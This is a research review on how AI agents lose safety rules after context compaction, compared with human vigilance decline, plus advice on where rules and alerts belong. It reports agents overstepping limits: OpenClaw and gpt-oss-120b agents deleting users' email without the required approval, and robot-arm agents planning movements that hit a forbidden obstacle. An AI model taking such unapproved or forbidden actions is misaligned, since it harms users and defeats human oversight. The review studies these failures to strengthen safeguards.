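No model broke a rule without compaction, so neither the request nor the preceding work was enough to cause a violation. After compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% when the agent had never received a rule. DeepSeek and Kimi had higher rates after compaction than with no rule, and Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task seem normal. But each figure comes from only 27 runs, so chance could explain these differences.

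To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen had three language models judge whether 81 of the summaries still contained it. By majority vote, the rule had survived in 18 summaries, and the agent never broke it in those cases. It broke the rule in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited a summary for GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary lacked it, but never after Chen put it back. Since only the presence of the rule changed, this comparison is the best evidence that removing the rule causes the violations.

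Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 had broken no rules after its own summaries in the main experiment, but it broke them in 53% of runs when DeepSeek wrote the summary. With DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% with Claude as the agent to 93% with DeepSeek, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizing model and not on the agent is too strong.

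Compaction mainly weakened compliance with company policies. Violations of these policies rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, which models often follow without being told, rose by six percentage points. Once a company's own rule disappears from the context, the model has no other source for it. Gamage's formatting rules may therefore resemble company policies more than safety norms that training already reinforces.

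Summary length also mattered. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen also used a tight limit in the main experiment, so agents with longer summaries may do better than the 30% reported there.

### Deleting email without approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it rapidly deleted email from her inbox anyway (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction, but thought she might also have missed another telling the agent to be proactive (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

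*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on this incident. The researchers asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

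The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30. Only 25 of the summaries included the rule requiring approval. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The second rate is close to the 40% in Chen's experiment.

The before-and-after comparison alone does not show that compaction caused the deletions, because it covers different parts of a session. Chen's control without compaction and the difference between sessions with and without the rule make compaction a much more likely cause.

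When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining violations may have come from errors elsewhere in the summary, which restating the rule does not correct. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary gave the task as deleting promotional email and spam, when the original task was to suggest deletions.

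### Which rules summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long records of chats, agents' work and online research. On average, the summaries retained only 17% of the rules. Retention varied greatly with the summarizer and the material. GPT-5.4-mini retained up to 98% in one setting and as little as 6.7% in another. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the rules, which the researchers had placed at the start.

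Shorter contexts improved retention. In the agents' records, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and then declined as the context grew. Stating that a rule was important also raised retention, from 9% to 22% in one case and from 24% to 38% in another. In the chat and research records, summarizers generally retained more rules from near the end of the context. Rules near the beginning had no similar advantage, so retention did not follow a U-shape. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the position of the instruction to summarize, which comes directly after the old context and is therefore closest to the latest rules.

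Rules about how to carry out a task survived least often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found something similar in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the context is gone once a summary omits it. The loss can go unnoticed because the agent can still recover that progress. For two models with million-token windows, task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction at anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

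Each further compaction can drop another rule. In the same study, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a faster loss. It tested 20 agent configurations from real products, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the summary instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The summaries retained 53% of safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after five. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

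### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy avoids these losses by storing the rules separately, so that they don't depend on the summarizer, and adding them back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It did not make agents refuse too much, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

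Software can achieve a similar result without extra storage if the rule is in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and that message is exempt from compaction. Chen found that violations did not increase in that case, but rose by 50 points when the same rules came from a user's message. Many rules arise during a session, however, so the software has to recognize them before it can preserve them.

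Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting rule to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the kind of record. To measure compliance, they had a model choose between an option that followed the rule and one that broke it. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list added. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* describes a system that sorts stored text by type and is designed to keep every safety rule when it compresses the rest. It preserved 96% of those rules over five rounds of compression.

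A model can still stop following a restored rule later. In Chen's tests, the forbidden request came directly after the compacted context, so the rule was always close to the request. In a real session, tens of thousands of tokens may follow before the next compaction. Shen and colleagues found that about 6,000 tokens were enough for GPT-5.5 to overlook some rules that were still in its context.

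## Whether the human and model declines share causes

People recover with rest and models with a fresh context, but similar remedies don't prove a similar cause. The physical causes must differ, since the brain runs on neurons and a language model on matrix multiplication. Any shared cause has to be more abstract, such as a limit that both face or a way of coping with it that both have learned.

At that level, there is a good case that the two declines share a cause. Observers and models both receive more information than they can fully use, so they have to ration their processing. People learn how to do this from experience, and models learn it from training text. Both may therefore do badly on tasks that require something unusual, such as watching for a signal that comes once in 150 movements or using one sentence in the middle of 100,000 tokens.

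That argument is too general to test, because almost any error by a system that learns would fit it. A shared cause has to be specific enough to predict which errors will occur and when. Five candidates are specific enough: a resource that work uses up, a stricter criterion for rare events, momentary lapses, competition for limited processing, and adaptation to past demands.

### A resource used up by work

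Depletion is a plausible cause of the decline in people because work physically changes the brain and rest restores detection. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that nobody can sustain perfect vigilance, partly because some brain cells adapt to continued activity and need time to recover. But they point out that a depleted resource does not easily explain how soon performance falls or how quickly a brief break restores it.

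Marwah and colleagues apply the term "cognitive fatigue" to models by analogy, but a model's parameters don't change as it works. If an engineer copies the context of a model that has just judged 1,000 records to an identical, unused model on another computer, the second model will compute the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences. It will therefore show the same decline as the first.

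A model's context is part of its state and carries the effects of earlier work, as an observer's brain does, which could suggest that the two declines are related. However, the context accumulates text, and nothing in it runs out. Sinha and colleagues also showed, by rewriting models' earlier answers, that the content of the text matters more than how much work produced it.

The number of items does affect model performance, however. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models batches of short items, such as film reviews to classify or sums to solve, and asked for an overall count or total. They used only items that every model got right individually. Success rates fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items and then collapsed, dropping below 20% for every model at 2,000. Padding the items with irrelevant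 sentences raised their average length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed the results. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the input, but length had no detectable effect among batches with the same number of items.

The fall in a model's overall success on longer batches looks like depletion, but a constant error rate per item could produce much of it, because a longer batch gives more chances for error. Some errors cancel out in a count, but adding up the results also gets harder with more items. Overall success therefore can't show whether the model judged the thousandth item less accurately than the tenth. Depletion may contribute to the human decrement, but a model has no resource that work uses up, so the two declines don't share this cause.

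### A stricter criterion for rare events

Human observers may adopt a stricter criterion because they gradually learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe a supporting analysis of 30 published studies, in which the ratio of reports to actual signals started above one and moved towards one as the watch went on. This change accounted for much of the stricter criterion.

Rarity alone doesn't always have this effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people became less willing to report rare targets when told after each decision whether it was right. Without that feedback, the shift was often smaller or absent, and in some classification tasks people became more willing to report the rare category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes shifts in both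 directions. One suggested explanation for the increased willingness is that people who keep finding nothing start to doubt their idea of the target and accept more borderline cases.

These results seem to conflict with Mackworth's, since feedback kept his observers' detection from declining. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. Mackworth's observers got feedback only about signals, whereas in a search task with feedback on every decision, most of the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none.

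Language models also have measurable criteria. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule gave the strength of the evidence for each answer, so the researchers could fit a curve and estimate sensitivity and criterion separately. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well with reasoning switched off, 18 were too reluctant to answer "Yes". Size does not determine the criterion, since of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward "Yes" and the other toward "No".

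Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. On a separate test of when to use a tool, this raised one Mistral model's rate of tool use from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. Training four models to imitate altered copies of themselves shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. A model, like a person, can therefore become more reluctant to report without becoming worse at telling cases apart.

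Models also respond to information about how common something is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and told them what share of AI texts to expect. When the stated share rises from 10% to 50%, the prior odds rise ninefold, so an ideal observer would add ln(9), about 2.2, to the log-odds of answering "AI". The base models, not yet trained as assistants, adjusted by less than this, as people often do, while most of the assistant versions adjusted by more.

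There is no evidence that a model's criterion becomes stricter during a long session in which targets are rare. Dong and colleagues measured the criterion that each model brought to the task, and Laubrock stated the share of targets in the prompt. A model monitoring for rare targets would have to infer that share from the record of the session. That could happen, because after 500 answers of "no signal" another one is a likely continuation. A model can also appear strict when targets aren't rare. Half of the posts in the test on depression posts were relevant, yet GPT-5's results correspond to a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 2.2.

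The most promising candidate for a shared cause is that both people and models adjust how readily they report something to how common they think it is. In people, this adjustment produces at least part of the vigilance decrement. That it also contributes to the decline in models over long contexts is still a prediction.

### Momentary lapses

People's attention fluctuates even when they are trying hard. Sharpe and Tyndall describe brain rhythms that strengthen and weaken perception several times a second, and "microsleeps" that become more frequent as a task goes on. On Mackworth's clock, the signal was a double jump, and anyone whose attention lapsed during one had no second chance to see it.

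A transformer has no such moments. It computes a vector for every token at every layer, whether it is the tenth token or the 200,000th. Picking the next token at random from the model's probabilities can cause an occasional odd error, but this randomness does not tend to increase over a session.

The text also stays in the context, so a model that doesn't use a sentence at one step can still use it at the next. This is one of the best arguments against shared causes. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* that people's detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A model's text always stays in view in this sense, yet the model's performance still declines.

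A language model does not necessarily use all the text available to it, and experiments on position and competing text support this. But that is a problem of selecting information, which is a different cause from momentary lapses in attention.

The closest thing to a lapse in models is skipping items. When Chen and colleagues asked for a judgement on each item as well as a total, models left some items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly always when there were 500 items or more. The model suggested dividing the work into batches in only 27 of these runs. Models can skip items by judging the first few and omitting the rest, which is more like giving up on the task than briefly losing attention. Lapses are well established in people, but these results give no evidence of a counterpart in models.

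### Competition for limited processing

Researchers disagree most directly about whether attention in people and attention in transformers are comparable. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) uses the N-back task, in which a person or model must say whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. Models get worse as N increases. The paper concludes that attention makes the task possible but also limits capacity, and likens this to selective attention in the brain, which filters out irrelevant information but creates a bottleneck.

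*From Cognition to Computation* (2024) rejects this kind of parallel. In its account, human capacity is limited, so attention lets only some information through for further processing. A transformer instead processes all the elements of a sequence at once, and its attention extracts relationships between them rather than coping with limited capacity.

Models ration processing in the sense that tokens compete for attention weight. The second paper is right that a transformer doesn't have to shift attention from one token to another, but the experiments with rival codes showed that, in small models, parallel processing doesn't remove this competition.

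Whether competition explains the human decrement is much less clear. Past jumps leave nothing on Mackworth's dial, so an observer has no more of them to sort through in the second hour than in the first minute. Competition could increase only within the observer, for example if stray thoughts took up more capacity as the watch went on. Evidence that this happens and causes the misses is mixed. Both systems therefore have limited processing, but it produces their declines in different ways, because a model receives more competing text while an observer changes internally as the display stays the same.

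Comparisons of capacity can also mislead. Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, calls working memory "the biological analogue of the AI context window". A context window can hold up to millions of tokens verbatim, whereas people can hold about three to five items in working memory. Such a limit also doesn't explain a decline over time, since it is the same at the start of a watch as at the end.

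Eliav also estimates that people could read 16,000 tokens with good comprehension in 2004 and can read 1,800 in 2026. The later figure is 284 seconds of reading multiplied by 5.28 tokens per second and by 1.2 for rereading. The reading speed has good support, but Eliav acknowledges that the reading time and the rereading factor are modelling assumptions. The observations of screen use behind them end in 2020 and had been level since 2016, so the supposed fall since 2020 is also an assumption. It also concerns reading habits, not detection during a watch.

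### Adaptation to past demands

The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who produced a U-shaped recall curve by training models on two kinds of memory task. They draw on rational analysis, a method in psychology for working out which behaviour would best meet the demands a system has faced, given its limits. They treat primacy and recency, the better recall of early and late items, as such behaviour in both people and models.

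Other results show that training shapes what models do well. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared common and rare versions of seven tasks, including variants of Pig Latin, a word game that rearranges the sounds of English words. Models did substantially better on the common version in every pair. Laubrock changed the training directly by adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether news texts came from a person or an AI. The model then judged newspaper and textbook passages better, but the rule it had learned failed on chat messages, where it tended to mistake human messages for AI and AI messages for human.

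People on watch also carry over expectations from practice trials, but they correct them during the watch. A model can adapt within a session only by picking up patterns from its context, and an engineer can delete that context.

The U-shape is also a poor match for the vigilance decrement, because detection on the clock test did not recover at the end. The comparison is limited, since one curve follows a person's work over time and the other compares positions in a text at one moment, but this difference also weakens the case for a shared cause. Salvatore and colleagues link models to human free recall, which offers little evidence about a person watching a dial. Untrained networks can also have a U-shape in the influence of their tokens, so adaptation is not the only source of the shape.

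Adaptation can explain both systems, and the evidence for it is good. But it is weak as a shared cause of these two declines, because humans and models face different demands, learn at different times and make different errors. The explanations would overlap in the criterion, which is how much evidence is needed to report a signal, if models turn out to learn during a session that signals are rare.

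Mao deliberately borrowed only a hypothesis from vigilance research, the idea of a detection threshold. In Mao's view, the human decrement is attentional and physiological, with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". This is convincing for depletion and lapses, but less so for the criterion, which a system without a body can also have.

### Hazards outside the assigned task

A model can also leave out something important because its instructions directed it elsewhere, even when the input is short and the work has just begun. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something visible while concentrating on something else. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added.

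Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the urgent finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none reported the urgent finding in any scenario.

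The same thing happened with images. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. Under that instruction, their d′ for stars and discs together ranged from 1.38 to 2.32, so they could tell images with an added object from images without one.

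Signal detection theory can't determine whether the omissions reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. GPT-4o reported no stars while counting ribs and made no false alarms, and hit and false-alarm rates of zero fit many combinations of the two.

Larger and newer models did not reliably avoid the problem. GPT-5 never reported the urgent finding under either narrow instruction, although one of the comparisons had only nine usable pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting it in 83% to 96% of cases. Its rate stayed at 96% even when it was told not to include any other finding or safety warning and that including one would be scored as a failure.

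Shin argues that obedience to an instruction is not a rival explanation, because the people in the gorilla experiments also missed things as a result of an instruction. The comparison is not quite equal, because the radiologists were told what to look for but were not told to keep quiet about anything else. A model that follows an instruction to mention only the nodule may still have processed the other finding. Opus 4.8 evidently did, since it explained in one reply that it could not ethically leave the finding out. Asking the other models afterwards would not show whether they had processed it the first time, because the scenario is still in their context and they can use it again.

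Laubrock's method would be a better test. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations. In several base models, probes identified almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, although the models' answers did not use this information. A probe for urgent findings could show whether a model that omits one still represents it.

Shin also thinks the mechanism differs from the human one, since transformers lack the same bottleneck. The number of questions seems to matter less than how much the model commits to reporting. A single question about the nodule reduced reports of the urgent finding to almost zero and produced the shortest answers. With three questions, the answers grew longer and Haiku's reporting rate recovered to 88%, but the OpenAI models stayed at zero. When a second model checked each narrow report for omissions,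 it restored the missing finding in all 24 scenarios. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios with no urgent finding.

None of this gets worse over time or as the context gets longer, so it isn't a decline. It matters here because long sessions often involve narrow tasks too. If an agent fails to mention a hazard after six hours of work, the wording of its instructions may be the cause, and it might have made the same omission in the first minute.

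### A proposed clock test for a model

Experiments so far usually change several things at once. The design proposed here would separate them. It uses the number task of Gyles and colleagues, with four readings per record and an average reading about 20 points higher during an attack. If each reading has a standard deviation of 20, the average of four has a standard deviation of 10, and the best possible observer has a d′ of 2. This is within the range of 1 to 2 that Swets and Kristofferson, quoted by Klein and Feltmate, recommended along with a false-alarm rate above about 2%.

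The model judges a series of records and then a test record. The question about the test record repeats the rule and explicitly asks whether the record shows an attack, so neither a narrow task nor a forgotten instruction can explain a miss. Five factors vary independently.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Records judged before the test record | 100 or 1,000 |
| Distance from the test record to the question | None, or 30,000 tokens |
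| Share of earlier records that were attacks | 1%, 10% or 50% |
| Filler | Ordinary prose, or similar records that need no judgement |
| Context | Continued, or fresh with only the instructions and the test record |

Filler at the start keeps every continued context at 60,000 tokens. At a fixed length, a test record farther from the question is also nearer the beginning, so the experiment needs a second set of runs at 120,000 tokens to separate the effects of distance and position. A third set should replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones, which would show how much of any decline comes from its own mistakes.

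Researchers can test a model repeatedly from the same point in a task, which they cannot do with a person. After 1,000 records, they can copy the context as often as they like and add a different test record to each copy. No test affects the next, and researchers can test equal numbers of attacks and normal records even if only 1% of the earlier records were attacks. This largely solves the problem of rare false alarms, which Skinner and Giesbrecht regard as a major limitation of research on people. For an observer with a d′ of 2 and the best cutoff for a 10% attack rate, 1,000 tests of each kind would estimate d′ with a standard error of about 0.1. The copies should come from many different series, since tests that share a history are not fully independent.

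Two further checks would make the scores easier to interpret. Some test records should be very obvious attacks, because misses on these would indicate lapses. Half the questions should ask whether the record is normal, so that "No" means an attack. Dong and colleagues used reversed questions and found that some seemingly conservative models mainly preferred the word "No".

Each candidate cause predicts a different pattern.

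| Candidate cause | d′ | c | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource used up by work | Falls as the model judges more records | No particular change | The fall remains when all earlier answers are correct, but disappears if the model only reads the records |
| Stricter criterion for rare events | Stays level | Rises with more records when attacks are rare | No rise when half the records are attacks |
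| Lapses | Seems to fall | Seems to rise | More misses on very obvious attacks |
| Competition for processing | Falls with similar filler | No particular change | Ordinary prose of the same length does much less harm |
| Adaptation to training | Highest where useful information usually sat in training | Depends on how common attacks were in training | Copies trained on different series make different errors on the same test |

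A fresh context should remove all of these effects except those of training, so researchers can't identify the cause from recovery alone. To test the last row, they would also need to train copies of one open model on series that vary in attack rate and in the position of the important record.

A rise in c would also be ambiguous, because the model might have estimated that attacks are rare or might just be continuing a long run of "normal" answers. To help tell these apart, researchers could delete those answers while keeping the records and their correct labels in a separate list. If c then fell back, the run of answers would be the more likely cause.

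People could judge the same series at one record every 1.5 seconds, which would take 25 minutes for 1,000 records. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* gives reason to expect a strong effect of frequency. In its experiment, people missed 29% of frequent targets at first and about 17% later. When targets were rare, misses rose from 40% to as much as 76%, although these figures are rough because each block had only two targets. If c rose in both people and models only when attacks were rare, and a burst of frequent attacks with feedback lowered it again in both, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger than it is now. If the model's d′ instead depended on the amount of similar text while people's responses changed with time on watch, the two declines would look alike but have different causes.

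## Where to put safety-critical information for people and for models

Employers and engineers have to place warnings and rules now, before anyone has run a clock test on a model, but the known causes of both declines are enough to guide them. People become less vigilant during a watch, so the timing of information matters most. A model stays the same while its context changes, so it matters where a rule sits in the context, what text surrounds it and whether it is kept when the context is compacted.

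### Shorter watches and rotation

Under an EU rule quoted in CASRA's airport security research newsletter, *Science Security* (2018), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes, then view none for at least ten. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this limit did not come from research on baggage screening and probably came from laboratory work on vigilance.

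Researchers tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. To count misses, the researchers used software that added pictures of weapons and other threats to some bags. The group with longer sessions found 85.5% of these threats and the other group found 85.7%. In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when images came quickly. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

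The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, and screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the trial is weak evidence about a full hour of screening. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports a simulation that did cover the full hour, in which ten-minute breaks reduced screeners' distress but had no effect on their performance.

Breaks may matter less in X-ray screening than on Mackworth's clock. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) note that screeners control when the next bag appears, so a brief lapse in attention need not cause a miss. As a session went on, screeners in the airport trial decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. This is consistent with a stricter criterion for flagging a bag or a less thorough inspection of the images, but the researchers did not know how many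 of the searched bags were harmless, so they could not rule out a loss of sensitivity.

No single interval suits every job. Sharpe and Tyndall's *Designing for human attention* cites research in which lifeguards' performance declined within five minutes under complex conditions. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends that controllers take a break every two hours, but reports that the benefit lasts only about half an hour after they return. Individuals differ too. In the airport trial, differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in hits as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

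Rotation requires more staff, and whoever takes over has not seen what happened earlier. Rotation is most worthwhile when signals disappear quickly, because rest can reduce lapses.

### Alerts at the moment of action

Mackworth's telephone call restored detection, but an instruction given an hour ahead did not. This supports warning people when they need to act. An alert that stays on the screen until someone responds also makes brief lapses less harmful, but it does not stop people from adopting a stricter criterion for responding, and frequent alerts can encourage this.

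Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising AI agents stop paying close attention to requests after approving them repeatedly. They recommend that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and present related actions together. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these measures.

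Signal detection theory suggests why fewer requests could help. Suppose a supervisor can tell wrong requests from acceptable ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, knows how common wrong ones are, and tries to make as few errors as possible. Refusing a wrong request is a hit, and refusing an acceptable one is a false alarm.

| Share of requests that are wrong | Criterion (c) | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
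| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |

The same supervisor catches six times as many of the wrong requests when they make up 20% of the total instead of 1%. Software can raise the share of wrong requests by approving harmless actions automatically, but it may also approve a harmful one, which the supervisor would never see.

The figures in the table assume that both errors are equally bad. If the supervisor considers a wrong approval 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the hit rate at a 1% share rises from 10% to 58%, and false alarms rise to 3.6%. An alert should therefore state what a wrong approval would do, such as "this permanently deletes 40 messages", instead of only asking for confirmation.

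### Test targets in real work

The pictures of weapons in the airport trial came from threat image projection, a system that many airports use to measure and train screeners. It inserts stored X-ray images of threats into the scans of roughly 1% to 4% of bags and immediately shows the screener whether a suspicious item was a test. The added images also make threats seem less rare.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether probe trials help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 probe displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the original 250, whether the probes came in one burst or at random moments. False alarms stayed rare.

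In another experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. They found more of whichever letter appeared in the test displays, and the improvement was larger when the letter appeared there more often. They got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in those displays.

The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 32 people. Test displays raised hits from 68% to 76%, mainly because people less often failed to look at the target. They looked earlier at items that resembled the frequent test target, but they did not inspect more items overall and were no more likely to recognize a target once they had looked at it. In this task, test targets improved where people looked, without a measurable change in their criterion. Mackworth's clock has only one place to look, so test targets might work differently there or not at all.

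Most of the evidence from airports is about measuring screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners over four years and compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. This shows that projection can identify weaker screeners, but not that it makes screeners better at finding real threats.

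Judging one person also takes many test images. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. A reliability of 0.9, preferable when a result affects someone's job, took 481 images on average.

If test images have visible flaws, screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images for such flaws, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image.

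### Rules at the start, the end or both

For models, most evidence on position comes from questions whose answers are somewhere in the text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a standing rule differs because it always applies and no question prompts the model to look for it. Results on rules are less consistent than the U-shape suggests.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of ten and whether models followed it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 160 rules, either in the system message or in the user's message before the task. Putting the rules in the user's message worked better for two models, by 5 and 7 percentage points, and worse for two others, by 2 and 9 points. The fifth model showed no clear difference.

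Position matters more when instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed contradictory instructions in realistic text, including a developer's prompt, a user's request and a file that the agent had opened. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the developer's instruction came first, surrounding text also made OpenAI's gpt-oss models follow it 15 to 30 points less often. A rule at the start of the context is therefore vulnerable to any later text that contradicts it.

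A copy near the point of use can counter this. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) put identical instructions about how to carry out a task in different places. Compliance was lowest, at 26%, when the instruction was in a tool's description, and highest, at 65%, when the researchers repeated it. But what the instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its location did, so rewriting an unclear rule may help more than moving it.

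Reminders usually add little length to the context, since a 40-token rule repeated 20 times takes up just 800 tokens. Outdated copies are more harmful. If a user changes a rule after 12 reminders, the context contains 12 statements of the old rule and one of the new. Software should therefore replace the previous reminder instead of adding another. It should also include only rules that apply to the next action, because the number of rules matters. *@skills* (2026) cites a test in which even the best model followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions.

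### Questions after documents, and repeated prompts

Developers advise placing standing rules separately from the immediate request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top of a prompt, above the question and instructions, when the input exceeds about 20,000 tokens. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Long context tips*, reports that putting the question at the end improved responses by up to 30% in tests, which is the best case rather than the typical gain. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also puts questions and specific instructions after the data. Schmid's *Gemini 3 Prompting* gives the same advice for task instructions but puts constraints on behaviour in the system message or at the very top.

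Putting the question after the documents keeps it recent, but the model then processes the documents without knowing what to look for. Repeating the whole prompt avoids this problem, because every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models that answered without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the improvement came from the repeated content.

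When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in five comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already provides some repetition. The benefit also varies between models. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition improved a GPT model's accuracy when it answered without reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

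The method turns a 200,000-token prompt into 400,000 tokens, which may slow the response or exceed the context window. Repeating only the question adds fewer tokens, but Leviathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which that brought no gain. In the lookup test by Liu and colleagues, however, a model found every item when the request appeared both before and after the list. Repeating the request on both sides of long data is therefore worth testing for lookup, but it is not a dependable remedy for other tasks.

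### Shorter calls and less competing text

Splitting a long input into separate calls shortens the context and keeps the rules close to the text the model must apply them to. Experiments by Chroma and by Hou and colleagues give this approach some support. However, when a call contains only one piece of the input, the model will miss any message elsewhere that changes what that piece means. The software also has to copy the rules into every call and combine the results, which can introduce new errors.

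In small models, one contradictory statement did more damage than thousands of neutral tokens, so removing competing text can help without splitting anything. The best text to remove is withdrawn instructions, superseded drafts and repeated copies of the same record. Like compaction, deletion may remove something the model will need.

### Limits outside the context

A program outside the model can enforce a limit even if the model ignores the rule or no longer has it. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write code to control a robot arm. In 32 simulated tasks, the arm had to move an object without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle. The prompt forbade touching the obstacle, and the agents often mentioned it in their reasoning, but they still planned movements that hit it.

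The researchers then added a program that stored the obstacle's position outside the conversation. Before the arm moved, the program checked the planned route. If the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, the program rejected the route and the agent had to plan another. Another procedure chose how to grasp or release objects near the obstacle. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra as percentages of runs.

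| Result | Rule in the prompt only | With the outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Did not move the obstacle | 34.4 | 91.9 |
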